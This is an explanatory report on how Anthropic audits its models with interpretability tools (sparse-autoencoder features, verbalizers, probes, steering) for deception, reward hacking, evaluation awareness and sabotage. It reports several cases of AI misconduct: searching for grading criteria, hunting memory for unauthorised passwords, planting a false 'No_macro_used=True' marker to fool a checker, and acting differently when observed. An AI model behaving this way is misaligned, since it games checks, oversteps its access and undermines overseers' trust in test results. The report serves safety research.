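Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, describes a more extensive audit. The company used SAEs to screen large numbers of training transcripts, which would have taken far too much computation with an NLA. It chose features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking, and flagged transcripts in which one of them fired unusually strongly. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed harmless cases, such as those where the model was only reading about deception. Researchers then reviewed the worst of the rest. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched the file system for the criteria used to grade its task. Anthropic sometimes fixed problems it found this way, but never used the features as a training signal, which avoids teaching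 the model to evade them.

To measure evaluation awareness, the team applied a verbalizer at the token just before each reply. By its readings, 7.6% of turns in the team's automated audits showed awareness, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In internal coding sessions, about 0.3% of turns showed awareness. A probe for the same property agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. Either tool could have been wrong, and the team gave more weight to transcripts that both flagged.

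To find out whether awareness affected behaviour, the team subtracted steering vectors for three related concepts: being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. Vectors for unrelated contrasts served as controls. With awareness suppressed, an early version of Mythos Preview mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. The largest increase was in helping users with harmful requests. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The steered model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

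Ordinary test results therefore made the model look somewhat safer than it was, but this experiment found no serious hidden misconduct. That offers limited reassurance, because the probe and the verbalizer agreed only weakly, so it is unclear whether the vectors captured all of the model's awareness, and stronger steering would have made its replies incoherent.

In one session from the same audit, the model searched a running program's memory for passwords it had no permission to use, and a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Suppressing the feature stopped the search, as expected. But amplifying it moderately also reduced the search, because the model then identified the danger and refused. An auditor who saw only that the feature was active couldn't tell whether it was increasing or reducing the search.

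### Unspoken reasoning about graders

During training, a model can also learn to recognise how its work is graded and aim for the score. Anthropic found an example in Mythos Preview, on a task whose instructions prohibited macros (small programs inside a document). The model used macros anyway and added an unused variable, `No_macro_used=True`, at the top of its script. The verbalizer described this as a marker meant to influence a checker, though the model had written nothing about a checker. The false marker is suspicious even without the verbalizer's output. Anthropic didn't test whether the reasoning the verbalizer described caused the model to add it.

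By June, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covered grader awareness separately. It reports that the model reasoned about being tested or graded at significant rates, and not always openly. This awareness increased during training, varied between kinds of coding task, and was lower in real use. Steering against it changed how the model communicated during coding tasks, which is some evidence that grader awareness influences the model's replies. The card also reports signs that the model internally recognised some of its reckless actions as violations while carrying them out.

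Open expressions of awareness are also becoming more common. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports significantly more of them than in earlier models. The increase makes some awareness easier to detect, but it also makes test results less reliable.

Anthropic's most notable recent change in its risk assessment came in its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, where it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not to interpretability. People could observe these incidents in the models' actions.

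Anthropic has also tested its audit process as a whole. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two harmless ones. The saboteurs were not trained to conceal their aims, so the test doesn't show that an audit would catch a model that hides them.

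All of these audit findings come from Anthropic, which trained the models and built most of the tools. OpenAI's researchers have used SAEs to find features that control emergent misalignment, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 partly to support outside safety work. These projects show that such methods can be applied to other companies' models, but they don't measure how much the methods add to a pre-release audit. Outsiders could measure that by having two groups audit the same unreleased model, one with access to its activations and one that can only chat with it, and comparing what they find.
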